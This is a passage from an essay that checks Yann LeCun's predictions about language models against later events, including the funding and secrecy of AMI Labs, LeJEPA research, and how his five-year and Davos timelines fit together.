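But LeCun did not predict that language would be easy. The success of language models surprised him, and the explanation came after it. Probably no one in 2016 would have called proving theorems or writing large programs the easy part of general intelligence, either. If every task that language models master is called easy afterward, nothing they do can count as evidence against the forecast.

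Language models have made some progress with physical tasks, which weakens the reply. They are still clumsy and slow, but one system completes 61 of 100 episodes on a simulated humanoid robot. The evidence still supports a more modest version of the reply, that learning from text went further than LeCun expected but reliable physical skill may need a different method.

### AMI Labs and the five-year estimate

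LeCun is now trying to prove his case at Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has raised $1.03 billion. Brown University took this as a sign that investors were starting to agree with him. That seems premature, because LeCun said in the same lecture that the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in language models, which is at least a hundred times as much.

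AMI Labs has made few results public. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The company has worked with partners to explore manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. Its researcher Pascale Fung has argued that world models are indispensable once AI moves into the real world, as 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reported in July. Her argument is narrower than the claim that all general intelligence needs world models.

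Researchers have made some progress on the underlying method. Shortly before LeCun left Meta, he and Randall Balestriero published *LeJEPA* (2025), which replaces the older remedies for collapse with a single penalty that pushes the encoder's descriptions towards a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. Tech Times reported that further preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 provided a proof about the right target for JEPA models, but showed that current models "stay brittle". This work has not yet produced a general agent, or even a robot that clearly outperforms those that use language models.

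LeCun's timetable has become cautious. In the April 2026 lecture he said that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced that they were "on a good path", but would not yet have built human-level intelligence. He added that for 70 years AI had always proved harder than researchers expected.

The estimate contains one testable claim, that human-level AI will not arrive before April 2031, and that claim is not yet due. The other half, that by then researchers might at best be convinced they have found a good path to human-level intelligence, is too vague to score because he doesn't say who has to be convinced or by what. It is also hard to reconcile with his Davos forecast that a new architecture would displace language models by January 2030. If both are right, the industry will abandon its most successful technology more than a year before the April 2031 deadline.
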